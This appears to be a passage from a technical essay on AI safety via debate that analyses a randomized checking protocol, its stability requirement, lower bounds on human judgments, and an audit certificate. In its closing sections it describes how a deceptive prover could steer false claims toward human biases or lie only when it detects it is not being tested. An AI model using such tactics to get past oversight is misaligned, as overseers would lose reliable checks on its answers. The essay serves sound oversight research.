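Alice might support a claim with a majority vote over 99 published papers, where each subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the claim. She says that 66 of the papers meet this standard. If most of the 99 papers do not, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, which makes the sensitivity 66/17, or about 3.9. Checking one of the 66 at random finds a false statement with a probability of at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4.

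If Alice says only 50 papers support her, a single false statement could reverse the vote. Bob would have a 1/50 chance of picking it, and the sensitivity is 50. Under a limit of ρ = 4, she loses at once, even if all 50 statements are true. The limit here requires her to claim at least 66 papers.

If Alice makes a false statement about a subclaim, she has to defend it next, and Bob again has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false part of her defence. At depth 5, a wrong answer therefore loses with probability at least (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,070 independent runs catch it with 95% probability. Alice never loses if her answer and all her statements about subclaims are right, the human judgments are right, and her arguments stay within the limit.

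The table compares three ways of checking one answer whose full argument has five levels with 99 subclaims each.

| Method | Subclaims Alice works out | Human judgments | Chance of catching a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check every claim at the lowest level | 9.5 billion | 9.5 billion | 100% |
| Doubly-efficient debate, if people always agree | 9.5 billion | 1 | 100% |
| Random picks, repeated 3,070 times | 1.5 million | 3,070 | 95% |

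The saving depends on stability. If a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims to be true, one false subclaim overturns it, so the sensitivity is q. The obfuscated argument with 20 rounds and two subclaims per round has a sensitivity of 2 in each round. Random picks would catch its single flaw about once in a million (2²⁰) runs, which is no better than checking steps at random. A developer could reject all such arguments by setting the sensitivity limit below 2, but this would also reject every correct proof of the same form.

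Beth Barnes raised the same concern about prover-estimator debate in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She called the stability requirement pretty strong because it excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate. She also said she didn't think the protocol solved the original examples of obfuscated arguments, where the difficulty was telling a fragile honest argument from a dishonest one. The protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same class of arguments, so her objection applies to it too.

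Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both players and argue that training reaches a dominant-strategy equilibrium more easily than a Stackelberg equilibrium, but their paper doesn't test this with a training experiment. In a single run, Bob's prescribed strategy isn't a best response, since a Bob who knew where the false statements were would win every time. The strategy is useful because its minimum chance of winning against a wrong answer doesn't depend on Alice's policy.

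The fixed opponent also needs no training, because a short program can solve for the weights and draw random numbers. Testers therefore don't have to wonder whether a network has learned the role. The weights are easy to find for a majority vote because all the papers count equally. An arbitrary rule with 99 subclaims could require considering up to 2⁹⁹ sets, so either the rule must be simple or the number of subclaims must be small.

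### The minimum number of judgments

No protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. Li and colleagues prove this for arguments whose sensitivity is at least ρ at every division and whose lowest-level questions are all different. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker, who sees the whole argument and may question Alice freely. To reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, this checker needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ judgments.

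The proof starts from the questions that a checker is likely to ask. Because the argument is sensitive, there is a set of lowest-level claims that would reverse the conclusion if their answers changed, and the checker has only a small chance of examining any of them. In a second world where human judgment differs only on those claims, the right verdict is the opposite one. The checker cannot tell the two worlds apart unless it asks about one of these claims, and with m questions the chance that it does is at most m/ρᵈ.

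In the example with 66 of 99 papers, ρ is 66/17 and ρ⁵ is about 882. Any checker therefore needs at least 794 judgments for 95% reliability. The 3,070 runs above are less than four times this minimum.

Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with the theorem even though it uses only one human judgment, because the theorem also counts Bob's predictions of human judgment, and he makes one for every claim. A protocol could escape the limit by using more than answers to questions. In classical interactive proofs, the verifier uses the code of the calculation, but nobody can read the code of a person's judgment. Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods could be adapted, but they leave open whether some weaker assumption about human judgment would help.

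### The certificate

A prescribed opponent lets the developer bound the share of wrong answers with ordinary sampling. Suppose it is proved that he beats any wrong claim with a probability of at least 1 − η. Let p be the share of Alice's claims that are wrong and w the share of test debates that he wins. He wins at least p × (1 − η) of the debates by beating wrong claims, and any victories over right claims only add to w. So

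w ≥ p × (1 − η), and therefore p ≤ w/(1 − η).

With the prescribed opponent, the developer can run the test without an answer key or the game's value. The developer also no longer needs a true best response or an estimate of the loss from a wrong answer, both of which the bound p ≤ ε/Δ required.

Suppose the test opponent wins none of 3,000 independent debates. If his true winning rate w were 0.1%, the chance of no wins would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that w is at most about 0.1%. With η = 0.05, at most about 0.105% of Alice's claims are wrong.

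Each of those 3,000 debates would have to include about 3,070 runs to bring η down to 0.05 in the depth-5 example, or about 9.2 million runs in total. Running each question once and using more questions is more efficient. A single run has 1 − η = 1/1,024, so the limit is 1,024 times w. If Bob wins none of 3.1 million single runs, the limit is 0.1%, with a third of the judgments. A limit of 1% takes about 307,000 runs, and a limit of 5% about 61,000. A developer could get this many judgments more easily from a model of human judgment than from people, but would then have to show that the model is reliable.

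Prover-estimator debate offers no such certificate, because no single estimator with limited computation has a proven chance of beating every dishonest prover.

### What the certificate assumes

Human judgments have to be reliable, and rejecting true claims has a different effect from accepting false ones. If people reject true claims at the lowest level, Bob wins debates that he should lose. This raises w, so the bound remains valid but can become useless. To certify a limit of 1% with single runs, w has to be below about 1 in 100,000. A judge who wrongly rejected 1% of true claims would make w a thousand times too high. The developer could have a larger panel review each of Bob's victories, adding about 3,070 reviews in 307,000 runs. The panel would remove random errors but not those that most people share.

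Errors in Alice's favour are more dangerous because they can make the bound false. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could place her false statements where people tend to be wrong. As in the bound based on exploitability, the developer must add the share s of questions on which Alice can do this, which makes the limit s + w/(1 − η). A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving raised the similar case of people who always rate pleasant-sounding claims as probable. Irving answered that such a bias can make the result unsafe even if people evaluate the entire argument, and called it a big issue. Buhl and colleagues accordingly list good human input as a separate premise of their safety case.

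The developer also depends on the rule that combines the subclaims. If people accept a rule under which a majority of correct papers can support a false claim, Alice can win with a wrong answer even when every subclaim is true, no matter how many papers support it.

When right answers have no stable arguments, Alice loses debates about them and the developer gets a high w. The test then fails to certify her, but it doesn't certify anything false. Nobody knows how often real questions have stable arguments. The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate came with a method for building them from many independent pieces of evidence. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* objects that the judge cannot verify that the evidence is independent, which the protocol's designers had already acknowledged. Its writer says no specialist had checked the post's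 argument.

The protocol by Li and colleagues can catch a wrong answer even when the papers aren't independent. If all 99 papers use the same faulty dataset, all of Alice's 66 statements are false, so Bob's first pick is certain to be false. Whether he wins still depends on the later rounds and on whether people recognise the fault.

The test questions must resemble the questions that Alice meets in use, and she must answer both in the same way. A prescribed Bob gives no protection against an Alice who recognises tests and lies only outside them. But the certificate needs no answer key, so the developer can sample questions from real use. Alice commits to an answer first, and a random draw then decides whether she has to defend it in a debate. By then she may know that she is being tested, but the guarantee covers any strategy she could adopt in the debate. These audits measure answers that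 people may already have acted on, so they can't replace testing before deployment.

Even if all these premises hold, the certificate covers only whether Alice's answers are right, not whether she is near equilibrium. Suppose her answer about the 99 papers is right, but one of her 66 statements is false. A Bob who knew which one could go straight to it, find a false part of every defence she offers and win, so her exploitability on that question would be 1. The prescribed Bob picks the false statement once in 66 runs on average and might then win only once in 256, so he could need about 17,000 runs to beat her once.
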